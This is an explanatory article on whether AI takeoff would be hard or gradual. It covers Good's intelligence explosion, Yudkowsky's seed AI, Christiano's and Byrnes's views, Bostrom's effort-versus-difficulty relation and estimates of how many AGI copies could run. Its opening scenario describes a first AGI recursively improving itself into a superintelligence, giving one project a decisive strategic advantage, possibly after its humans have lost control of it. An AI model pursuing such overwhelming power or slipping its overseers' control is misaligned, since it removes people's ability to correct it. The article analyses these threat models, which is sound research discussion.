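# Hard or gradual takeoff: whether the first AGI is expected to improve itself and outrun every rival

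## The claim and its separate parts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Researchers call the transition from AGI to superintelligence *takeoff*, and they have argued since at least 2001 about how long it would last and who would end up in charge. A *hard takeoff* (also called fast takeoff or "foom") would last days to months, too short a time for rivals or institutions to respond. A *gradual takeoff* (also called soft or slow) would last years or more, and weaker systems would change the world before the strongest ones arrived.

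In the best-known story of a hard takeoff, one project, perhaps a company or a government laboratory, builds the first AGI a few months ahead of everyone else. The project sets it to work on AI research, and it finds a better design for itself. The redesigned system is a better researcher, so the next improvement comes sooner, and the one after that sooner still. Within weeks the project has a superintelligence, while its closest competitor has an AI about as capable as the people who work there. The *first mover*, the project or system that reached AGI before the others, now holds a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals together. The humans at the project may or may not still control their AI by then.

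### Where the story comes from

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and the statistician I. J. Good described a version of the self-improvement argument in 1959, according to Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The version people still quote is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good called what follows an "intelligence explosion".

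Good's argument supports the story above less well than its reputation suggests. Good's machine is already superintelligent when the explosion starts, so the argument leaves out the step from AGI to superintelligence, which is the one that matters here. Good also gave no number of weeks for the explosion and did not argue that one project would win. Good guessed that the first such machine would probably use "vast artificial neural circuitry" and that machines would design all the later ones on principles nobody could foresee.

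Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI), added speed and a single winner to the claim. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) took as its default scenario one "seed" AI that becomes superintelligent and has, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". In that paper, a hard takeoff meant one lasting weeks or hours. Yudkowsky considered this scenario the most likely, and also chose it out of caution, since a safety method that works in the worst case should work in milder ones.

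Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) defines a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". *Recursive self-improvement* means AI doing the work that produces better AI, which then does that work better. In the paper's account, a young seed AI could improve only small parts of itself, and only where programmers had supplied a clear measure of success. Dramatic self-improvement would begin after it had acquired a good deal of general intelligence.

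### What improving an AI involves

Nobody built a seed AI in that sense. The leading systems of 2026 are large language models, which their makers improve in a different way than Yudkowsky had in mind.

Training such a model starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The training software feeds the network text, compares its prediction of the next word fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the weights to make the correct prediction more likely. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Developers then train the network further on examples of good answers and on tasks that a computer can check, such as programming problems, strengthening whatever led to success. The main training run can use many thousands of chips for months.

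The goal of AI research is to make the next training run produce a better model. Researchers think of a change, such as a new way to arrange the network or to choose its training text, and write the code for it. They then test it, usually on small models, because most ideas fail and full training runs are expensive. The ideas that work go into the full run. An AGI of this kind would mostly "improve itself" by doing this work on its successor. It would not need to rewrite its own weights, and nobody knows how to tell which of the billions of weights to change. Working through a successor affects how quickly it could improve, because an AI that thinks quickly can get through the ideas and the code quickly, but experiments and training runs also take chips and hours.

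### Four claims

The story needs all of the following to be true.

1. The first AGI can improve AI.
2. Its improvements compound, each one making the next easier or larger.
3. They compound within days or months.
4. The leader's gap grows until no one can contest it.

Whether the opening claim holds depends largely on how the AGI works. The claim sounds almost true by definition, because AI research is intellectual work and an AGI can do intellectual work, but "roughly the whole range" allows exceptions. A *brain-like AGI*, which learns by the same principles as a mammalian brain, might understand its own workings no better than people understand theirs. The same goes for a *whole brain emulation*, a computer simulation of one scanned brain detailed enough to behave like it. An AGI could also be too expensive to run in large numbers. If it needs a whole data centre to match one engineer,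 each data centre adds only one engineer's work.

Compounding requires more than improvement. Suppose a model makes its successor 10 percent better at research. Progress speeds up if the next 10 percent takes the same amount of work, but slows down if it takes twice as much, even though every version is better than the last. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use an older distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns, while in the strong form the system gets better at improving itself. They judged in July 2026 that no deployed system had convincingly reached the strong form. Their standard is demanding because it requires systems to improve themselves autonomously. A laboratory where people and models build the next model together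 can have a feedback loop without meeting it.

Another part of the claim is that self-improvement will be fast. A national economy also compounds, because better tools help people make better tools, but it grows only a few percent a year. An *intelligence explosion*, a large acceleration of AI progress caused by recursive self-improvement, could in principle take a decade. For it to take only weeks, each round of improvement has to be short, and there have to be enough rounds before the gains run out.

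The claim that the leader will outrun every rival depends on what the rivals do. It can fail if they are only slightly behind and enter the same feedback loop, or if they steal the leader's results. It can also hold without an intelligence explosion, if one project outspends the others for long enough.

Someone who gives each of the four claims a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole scenario about a 24 percent chance. The numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a person can think each claim is likely and still think the whole scenario is unlikely.

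### Speed, smoothness and concentration

"Hard" and "soft" tend to combine several questions, and a good part of the disagreement comes from people separating them differently. One question is whether ability rises smoothly or in jumps. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that a smooth rise can still be steep. The face of Mount Everest is continuous, with every point barely higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but you wouldn't want to ski down it. The post discusses a forecast by Tom Davidson of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy that has no jumps. In it, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them, and one to twelve months to go from AGI to superintelligence. The short end of that range is a hard takeoff by the definition above.

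A gradual takeoff can still be fast. Paul Christiano, the researcher most associated with the gradual view, defines it by economic growth. As Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expects world output to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown for long, so this takeoff is "slow" only compared with foom. A sudden jump is also possible without a fast takeoff. One new idea could lift AI from well below human level to human level in a single experiment, after which progress returns to its old pace.

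Whether one project could take over is another separate question. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that even a future like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, had at least a 30 percent chance of letting one project get far enough ahead to do so. History partly supports this, since a handful of technologically advanced states divided up most of the world without any sudden leap in ability, though there were always several of them and they held each other in check. Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which compares two rivals to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Very fast progress can therefore leave the leader's head start, measured in time, unchanged.

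*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, on Issa Rice's wiki, sorts five well-known views along similar lines. Besides Yudkowsky, Christiano and Kokotajlo, it covers the economist Robin Hanson, who argued against Yudkowsky in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), and Eric Drexler, who expects advanced AI to be many specialised services with no central agent. In the table, "threshold" means the level of AI ability at which takeoff begins.

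| View | Big changes to the world before the threshold? | Intelligence explosion? | One project suddenly far ahead of everyone else combined? | Can one project gain a decisive advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hanson | Yes | No? | No | No |
| Drexler | Yes | No? | No | No? |

The question marks are Rice's, and the two in the explosion column probably make the disagreement look bigger than it is. Rice quotes Hanson as accepting that an AI-based economy would grow faster than today's, but Hanson disputes that one system would outgrow the rest of the world. Drexler also expects AI to speed up AI research, with the feedback running through the whole collection of services. Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely. So most of the disagreement is about what happens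 before the threshold and whether one project can pull far ahead of the others.

Kokotajlo's row is the least reliable. Rice notes that it should be split because Kokotajlo has several scenarios in mind. Rice also notes that a decisive advantage without a sudden lead is unstable, because whoever had one could probably gain a large lead soon afterwards. Rice considered adding a column for speed, measured in clock time, but left it out, doubting that the real disagreement was there.

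### Effort and difficulty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) put the question of speed into one relation, which *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter guide for an online reading group, sets out:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is the effort going into improving it (Bostrom's term is "optimization power"), and $R$ is how hard the system is to improve ("recalcitrance"). Doubling the effort at constant difficulty makes intelligence rise twice as fast. The relation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing without assumptions about how $O$ and $R$ will change. Bostrom argued that effort would rise around human level and that difficulty would probably fall. He concluded that a takeoff of minutes to days ("fast") or of months to years ("moderate") was more likely than one of decades. Under one set of assumptions, with difficulty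 held constant, the equation gives infinite intelligence after 18 months. Bostrom did not mean this literally. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out that he offers the equations in his book "for illustration only" and grants that difficulty would rise near the physical limits of computing, if not before.

As an example of rising effort, Alexander quotes a rough calculation of Davidson's that fits the relation well. Here $I$ is the efficiency of AI software, counted in doublings. If 20,000 good researchers now double it every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If doubling is 100 times harder by the time AGI arrives, it will take 4 million. Training an AGI takes far more computing than running one, and on Davidson's assumptions a tenth of the chips from the training run could afterwards run about 100 million AGIs, each as productive as a person. Effort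 has then gone up 5,000-fold and difficulty 100-fold, so progress is 50 times faster and a doubling takes about two weeks. (Davidson, rounding generously, says a month.) The weak point is the assumption that 100 million researchers can work side by side without waiting for one another, or for a free chip to run an experiment on.

Effort can also rise because the AI's own work feeds back into it. Bostrom called the point where the system itself does most of the work of improving it "crossover", and the reading-group guide gives an example of how far from crossover a useful product can be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its staff spend a couple of minutes a day searching, about 0.5 percent of their working hours. The company then saves 0.05 percent of its working time, and its next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast, which is a feedback loop too small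 to notice.

One of Bostrom's examples of low difficulty was reading. If a machine could reason as well as a person but knew very little, and had the whole internet available to it, a short burst of computing would add more ability than years of new ideas, until the text ran out. A commenter on the guide asked why a machine with human-level intelligence would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to that level. This objection has held up well for large language models, which get their ability by training on enormous amounts of text, so the gain from reading is largely used up before AGI arrives. The commenter made the same argument about hardware, that a project that could gain a lot by buying more chips would normally have bought them before its system reached human level.

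## A first AGI modelled on the mammalian brain

The scenario begins with the claim that the first AGI can improve AI. That claim is easiest to doubt if the AGI works like a brain. Eight billion people have general intelligence, and none of them has redesigned their own brain to be smarter. A brain-like AGI might be able to learn almost any job and still be no better than its makers at designing the next AGI.

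"Modelled on the mammalian brain" can describe quite different projects, though, and the doubt is much stronger for some than for others. Engineers could copy one particular brain in detail, copy only how brains learn, or follow the order of evolution and build a machine as capable as a rat before attempting one as capable as a person.

### Copying one brain

In the procedure for whole brain emulation that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described in their 2008 roadmap, technicians preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and image every slice under a microscope. Software then traces the neurons and their connections, and a computer simulates the activity that would pass through this network. Nobody needs to understand how the brain produces thought to do this, just as nobody needs to understand a book's language to photocopy it. If it works, the emulation has the memories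 and skills of the person whose brain it was.

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces a brain's internal causes as well as its outputs, and call a model that matches only the outputs a simulation. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. By this definition, the "digital twin" of the human brain that Stanford University announced in November 2026 will be a simulation. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people. Scans of that kind can't pick out single neurons.

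Strict brain emulation has got about as far as insects. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. Six months earlier the company Eon Systems showed a replica of a fly brain, with 139,255 neurons, walking and grooming in a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that this replica can't form memories, because it has no rules for changing its connections. That is a serious omission for AGI, since the ability to learn is most of the reason to copy a brain.

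Mapping a whole mammalian brain is much further off. The largest piece of mouse brain densely mapped so far is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons, out of some 70 million in the whole brain. The largest piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of mapping one neuron at about $16,500 for the first worm and roughly $100 in recent work on fish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

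A map also leaves out much of what a working model needs, such as how strongly each connection acts. Researchers want to fill this in by recording living brains, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. An emulated human therefore seems unlikely to be the first AGI. Another AI could do most of the work of building one, but then the emulation probably wouldn't be the first.

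### Copying the way brains learn

Most people who expect brain-like AGI have something simpler in mind. The cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, looks much the same whether a patch handles vision, hearing or speech. Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot and then turned to neuroscience, argued in his 2004 book *On Intelligence* that every patch runs the same learning algorithm and that what a patch does depends on the signals it receives.

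Experiments on ferrets, published in 2000, support this. Researchers rerouted nerve fibres in newborn animals to send signals from the eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That part developed edge detectors like those in visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than normal. Jacob Cannell later described the whole brain as a "universal learning machine". On this view, genes supply a learning rule, a rough wiring plan and some basic rewards, and experience supplies nearly everything else.

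Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AGI safety, has developed the idea furthest as a forecast about AI. In his account, the cortex starts out more or less random and learns to predict the world and to plan. Older regions, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply innate rewards for food and other people's approval, and innate penalties for pain. An AGI modelled on this would combine a cortex-like learning program with a reward program written by its engineers. It would start with no knowledge, and Byrnes (2025) guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that it would grow up in a couple of weeks instead of decades.

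Byrnes's main evidence that such an algorithm exists is that people have one. It has to fit in the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information and has to describe the rest of the body too. Evolution also had little time to change it after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, yet people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets. This is good evidence that a fairly compact algorithm is possible, but only weak evidence about how hard the algorithm is to find. Byrnes agrees that nobody knows how the cortex works. There are dozens of contradictory theories, and the simulations based on them are toys.

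Hawkins's Thousand Brains Project develops open-source software along these lines, and a few other researchers publish small models. Byrnes studies how to make such an AGI safe, and hopes that nobody manages to build one before someone has worked that out.

### Rat before human

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to start the company Advanced Machine Intelligence, has long argued that AI should reach the level of a cat or a rat before anyone expects it to reach the human level. A cat has no language, but it understands objects well enough to plan a jump onto a shelf. LeCun's proposed design centres on a *world model*, a network that learns, largely from video, to predict what will happen next. It predicts a simplified description of the scene, without details like the movement of every leaf. A planner tries out possible actions inside the world model and picks the one expected to best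 meet the system's objectives.

This approach copies the brain's general division of labour and roughly the order in which its abilities evolved, but does not try to match its neurons. If AI develops in that order, weak general systems must come before strong ones. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *The first AI probably won't be very smart* (2014) found it hard to imagine anyone making a superhuman AGI before a chimpanzee-level one.

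### Learning, editing and research

People who call an AGI "non-recursive" may be denying it any of three abilities, and it could have one without the others.

*Learning from experience* changes the connections in the brain but not the rule by which they change, as when a person learns to drive. *Editing one's own code* means changing that rule or some other part of the design. *Research on a successor* means finding out how to build a better AI, which human engineers do without editing their own brains.

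A brain-like system learns from experience by construction. It need not be able to do either of the other things, as the table shows.

| System | Keeps learning from experience? | Can usefully edit its own workings? | Can do research on a successor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Yes | No | A trained few can |
| Emulation of one person | Yes, if the model includes changing connections | Only by trial and error | If that person could |
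| AGI with a cortex-like algorithm | Yes | The algorithm perhaps, what it has learned hardly | Yes, after enough learning |
| Rat-level system | Yes | No | No |
| Large language model of 2026 | Mostly not, once training ends | The code around it, but hardly its weights | Partly |

Large language models have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to people. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that a language model does not remember in one conversation what a user explained in the last, unless its makers have added a way to carry the information over. Yet the same models can write and test the code for an AI experiment.

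Recursive self-improvement depends mainly on whether the AGI does AI research. An AGI that learned all day and did no AI research would get better at its job, perhaps much better, but the next AGI would be no easier to build.

### The case that it would stay as it is

One argument is that a brain is too interconnected to improve. It has no separate modules that an engineer could swap out, and each memory is spread over many connections that also do other things. As an example, the 2014 post noted that anyone could buy a copy of their own genome for a few thousand dollars, but nobody had used it to make themselves smarter.

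Commenters on *The first AI probably won’t be very smart* replied that people can read their DNA but can't rewrite the brain that it built. They also can't test their ideas. Someone who changed a few letters of DNA to raise intelligence would have to wait years for a child to grow up before finding out whether it had worked. A software brain has no such delay. An emulated researcher could make a thousand copies, change something small in each, give them all a test, keep the best one and delete the rest. It wouldn't need to know why the change had helped. (Whether an emulated person would agree to any of this is another matter.)

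The tangle is a weaker objection to self-improvement in an AGI with a cortex-like algorithm, because programmers would have written the algorithm. It would be ordinary code, perhaps not very much of it, and the AGI could read it as easily as they could. What the AGI had learned would be tangled, but a better algorithm could learn it again from the start. Byrnes lists some improvements that would take hardly any insight: more neurons, higher speed, stronger curiosity, and copies that pool what each has learned.

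Another argument is that an animal-level system can't do research. This is true of a rat-level system, so people would have to do all the work of getting from there to human level. But a rat-level system isn't an AGI, so the argument only postpones the question of whether the first AGI would improve itself. The length of the delay depends on what separates a rat's brain from a person's. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and if Byrnes is right that the two run nearly the same algorithm, engineers could get from chimpanzee level to human level mostly by making the network bigger. If human thought needs extra machinery that other mammals lack, reaching human level could take years.

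Even if the first AGI is as good as a human AI researcher, it would add only one researcher to the thousands already working in the field.

### One copy and a million copies

In Davidson's calculation, 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years. If the first AGI is as productive as one of them, and progress is proportional to the number of researchers, the next doubling comes 53 minutes early with the AGI's help.

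If the owners run a million copies at human speed, research effort rises 51-fold. A doubling would then take two weeks if the work divided perfectly, which it never does. If progress rises only with the square root of effort, so that a hundred times the staff get ten times as much done, the million copies make research about seven times faster and a doubling takes a bit over three months. A shortage of chips for experiments would slow it further. Three months is far longer than 53 minutes, and the AGI is no smarter here than in the case where it made no difference.

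Software can be trained once and then copied, whereas each human scientist takes some 25 years to raise and train. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines a society of copied emulations whose economy doubles about once a month, although the emulations have ordinary human minds.

The outcome then depends on how fast each copy runs and what it costs. The 2014 post mentioned a simulation of about 1 percent of a human brain, in which one of the world's largest computers took 40 minutes to produce one second of activity, 2,400 times slower than real time. A million AGIs running at that speed would do the work of about 417 people and bring the next doubling forward by 15 days. One commenter said that faster chips would soon close the gap, and the post's author replied that computers were by then gaining more processors, not faster ones. Others pointed out that adding processors suits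 a brain simulation well, since neurons all work at the same time.

Memory would be the tighter limit for emulations. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of a mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes. If human neurons need no more than that, emulating one human brain would take 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes, the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest AI chips of 2025. A data centre with 100,000 such chips could run 11 to 22 emulated people. With so few emulations per data centre, the argument from numbers holds up well, and the first emulated researcher would change little until computing became far cheaper.

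Byrnes guesses that an AGI with a cortex-like algorithm could match human ability at human speed on one gaming graphics chip. The same data centre could then run 100,000 AGIs or more, and Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions. The one-chip guess depends on Byrnes's views about which computations the brain performs, and other people's estimates could easily differ a thousandfold. If each AGI needed a thousand chips, the data centre would run 100 of them, which would add half a percent to the assumed research effort.

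Whether a brain-like AGI would be just one more researcher depends mostly on how much each copy costs. Copies made by emulation would probably be expensive at first, but nobody knows what they would cost by the other routes.

### What came first instead

The first broadly able AI systems were large language models, which came from none of these projects and resemble brains only loosely. Both are networks of simple units whose connections change with learning. But a language model learns from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and its connections stop changing before the public uses it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) points to the brain's great variety of cell types and complex networks, which might still hold ideas for improving AI.

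The expectation that animal-level AI would come first has also held up poorly. Language models passed law exams before anyone had a robot that could look after itself as well as a rat can. The models started by learning from human writing, so they skipped most of what a young mammal learns first.

The brain-based argument concluded that broadly useful AI would spread through the world while people still did the work of improving it. That part came true, though through AI that wasn't modelled on the mammalian brain. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, and human researchers were still doing most AI research, though AI's share has grown since. These systems did not go from the laboratory to superintelligence before the public had tried them.

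A brain-like AGI was supposed to stay out of AI research because of how it was built. Language models have no such limit in their design. The early ones were not good enough at AI research, but each new model is better at it.

### Why Byrnes expects a brain-like successor

Byrnes thinks the first AGI could still be brain-like. That would be ruled out if language models already are AGI, or will be after a few more improvements. In *My AGI safety research* (4 December 2026), Byrnes repeated his view that the cortex's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful.

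Part of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. *Foom & Doom 1* sets a stricter standard than the ability to do roughly the whole range of intellectual work. Byrnes's test case is an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. In 2025 Byrnes judged that existing systems were nowhere near this, doubted that language models would ever get there, and expected AGI in "probably 5–25 years".

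The deeper reason has to do with learning. A language model produces text one fragment at a time. For each fragment, it passes everything written so far through a fixed stack of layers, and its weights don't change in between. To illustrate what this rules out, Byrnes imagines, in the discussion of *You can’t imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), training a language model on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) removed, along with everything that depends on it. Byrnes then imagines giving the model some linear algebra textbooks and asking it hard questions that go beyond them.

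Byrnes predicts that it would fail. Understanding each concept in the textbook requires understanding earlier ones, as eigenvectors require matrix multiplication. A student learns the concepts over weeks, as the connections in their brain change and sentences that were gibberish start to make sense. The model has to work out all the concepts from scratch for every fragment of text it writes, using a limited number of layers. Byrnes thinks taking notes doesn't help, because the notes would rely on concepts the model doesn't understand.

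Nobody has run the experiment, but Byrnes points to indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which makes sense if models are good with concepts from their training and bad with new ones. Byrnes also says that mathematicians hadn't seen language models come up with useful new conceptual frameworks.

A critic in the same discussion thought notes could do more than this. When a model writes down a conclusion that took all its layers to reach, the next pass can start from that conclusion, and further training could teach the model to write explanations it can easily absorb. Byrnes answered that no explanation, however good, could get a model with no linear algebra to understand eigenvectors in one pass. At least one other participant found his argument convincing. Another mentioned a method that the company Sakana published in February 2026 for quickly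 updating a model's weights from a document. Byrnes didn't accept this as full continual learning.

The critic's other point, which matters more for takeoff, is that AI research may not require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra. The field's basic concepts are already in the training data, and there are many improvements left to find with them. If so, language models could automate AI research without meeting Byrnes's standard for AGI, and the feedback loop could start without a brain-like system.

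The first AGI might also be only partly brain-like. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* who had built models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, suspected that the main thing language models lack is a counterpart to such regions. If so, AGI would probably be a language model with some extra parts. It would start out with everything language models have learned about AI research, so the argument that a brain-like AGI can't do research would hardly apply to it.

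Even if Byrnes is right about the new algorithm, its inventors would have language models to help them study and improve it from the first day. Byrnes doubts that this would matter much, and compares language models to other research tools such as programming libraries and search engines. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts a sudden takeoff from brain-like AGI, with or without self-improvement.

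## Whether ability could jump without self-improvement

If the first AGI can't improve itself, people have to do the research at human speed. Takeoff could still be sudden if very little research remained. For example, a small team might have an unimpressive AI that a few months of ordinary tinkering would turn into a superintelligence. Bostrom models the rate of progress as effort divided by difficulty, and here the difficulty is so low that progress is fast without any increase in effort.

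Takeoff could be sudden even if the first AGI can't redesign itself. Its speed also depends on how much work it takes to get from an unimpressive AI to a superintelligent one. Byrnes thinks a few people could do that work in a couple of years at most. Christiano expects it to take a lot of work and to yield many valuable products along the way.

### A few person-years of research

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes starts from the claim that the cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has worked out yet. Eight billion people share one brain design, and they can learn industrial design, or how to steer an unfamiliar robot by remote control, without anyone adapting their brains first. Byrnes expects an AGI with such an algorithm to learn new work in the same way. Most people who expect powerful AI soon think that AIs will do the engineering needed to bring AI into each new kind of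 work, but Byrnes thinks this engineering won't be needed.

Byrnes next argues that training would take little computation. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, mostly in 2022. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AGI could go from knowing nothing to human level with a thousandth of that. One gaming graphics card could do this but might need many months, so Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips. If each chip does 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs without pause, ten would finish in 23 days, close to the couple of weeks Byrnes allows.

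*Foom & Doom 1* estimates that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get this kind of AI from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence, or at most two years for a team of 15. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to a fast takeoff, closing the same gap takes millions of person-years.

The estimate is so low partly because Byrnes puts the starting point late. Language models can already do so much that a new kind of AI will get little attention or money until it can do something they can't. Language models also became useful quickly by imitating human writing, while a brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. In Byrnes's view, it takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human but little more to get it far beyond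 that. He can't think of an obstacle that would stop a brain-like system short of superintelligence without also stopping it from using language or doing valuable intellectual work, in which case it would still look irrelevant.

Byrnes puts the time from irrelevance to superintelligence at zero to two years. At the low end, a single training run goes from one to the other, perhaps within a week. Two years is too long for a hard takeoff, if that means days to months, but it isn't a typical gradual takeoff either, because weaker versions wouldn't have changed the world first. Byrnes doubts anyone would sell them, because the research would be too cheap to need revenue and an engineer could make a much better version in the weeks it would take to prepare the current one for sale.

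The new superintelligence wouldn't know everything. It might be unable to answer a question about cryptocurrency, but after a day of reading and trying out code, it would understand the subject better than any human expert.

Self-improvement plays a part only near the end of this scenario. Byrnes argues that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, it is excellent at everything else too, so self-improvement would merely shorten an already short period. He thinks Yudkowsky overemphasized it.

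All these figures are guesses, and the estimate of 0 to 30 person-years rests on the doubtful assumption that a simple algorithm would be quick to develop. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied to *Foom & Doom 1* that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet getting from the basic idea to the models of 2025 took many years of research. If the cortex's algorithm is similar, a team could understand it and still have most of the work left to do.

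### What MIRI made of self-improvement

Some of the people most associated with foom have also separated it from self-improvement. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares and Bensinger, who both worked at MIRI, explained why MIRI had talked about the idea so much. They recalled that around 2008, most people who discussed AGI at all said that it was impossible, that it couldn't far exceed humans, or that it would leave economic growth much as before. Recursive self-improvement was a simple reason to think otherwise, since a sufficiently smart AI could make itself smarter. They said the argument was meant to show how far AI would eventually go, and it didn't depend on self-improvement coming first.

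Soares and Bensinger still think the argument is right, but their view of the order of events changed over the following decade. People might stumble on an AGI that could "do crazy stuff" before it had improved itself much. If the first AGI's design is so tangled that even the AGI can't understand it, the AGI might work out how to build dangerous technology before it works out how to improve itself. They also thought it plausible that the first general reasoners could improve themselves a lot by studying their own design.

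One commenter objected that this account of the past was too kind, because MIRI had originally planned to build a seed AI, which made self-improvement central to its picture of the future. Yudkowsky's papers from 2001 and 2002 support the commenter. But if Soares and Bensinger are right about the order of events, evidence that the first AGI can't improve itself is much less reassuring than it sounds.

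### Chimpanzees and people

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence that ability could jump without self-improvement is human evolution. Chimpanzees and people share nearly all their genes, but only people can build nuclear power plants. That difference evolved through a fairly small number of genes, without any ape redesigning its own brain.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* scales the evolution from chimpanzee to human to the history of AI research. Animals have been evolving for about 500 million years, since the Cambrian period, and the human line separated from the chimpanzees' about 7 million years ago. If those 500 million years correspond to the 67 years of AI research up to 2022, the step from chimpanzee to human takes about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double the world economy, so progress at that pace would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's standard.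 Alexander himself calls the comparison very forced, since nothing ties the two timescales together. He also notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships.

Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to produce technology. A chimpanzee that is slightly better at science has no more offspring than its neighbours, so easy improvements in that ability could go unused for millions of years. AI companies want their systems to be useful, so they will make an easy improvement as soon as they find it. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs better and better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but a company that cared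 about profit would never have been in that position.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a commentary on Christiano's arguments followed by a long online conversation, Yudkowsky answered that this explains why evolution was late to find the improvement, but not why the improvement did so much. Evolution selected people for things like making hand axes and outwitting one another, and the same brains could also do nuclear physics. So at least one small change in the design of a mind brings a huge gain in ability. AI researchers might find that change before they have built anything of intermediate ability.

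Commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that evolution suggests gradual progress, because it keeps a change only if it helps straight away. The brain's algorithm must therefore consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared, and an AI with half of them should do something useful too. Another commenter replied that engineers copying a brain might find the parts in a different order. The steam engine developed from simpler machines that worked, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece may get nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Rats may also have all the important parts of the algorithm already, and the later changes may have been things like extra blood vessels for a bigger brain. In that case, an engineer could scale up the algorithm just by changing one number and buying more chips.

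The comparison with chimpanzees does show that a small difference in design can lead to a large difference in ability. It is weaker evidence about speed, because people needed thousands of years of accumulated culture to get from hand axes to reactors. Robin Hanson sees the human jump as a one-time gain from learning to pass on knowledge. Large language models already have much of that gain, since they train on what people wrote down. Alexander concluded that the example shouldn't count for much, and this seems right for language models. It is more relevant to Byrnes's kind of AI, which would have to learn without imitating text.

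### A slightly worse version first

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* makes the case for gradual change. Its main claim is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That one would still be enormously valuable, so people would use it, and the world would already be changing fast when the better one arrived. Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in Yudkowsky and Christiano.

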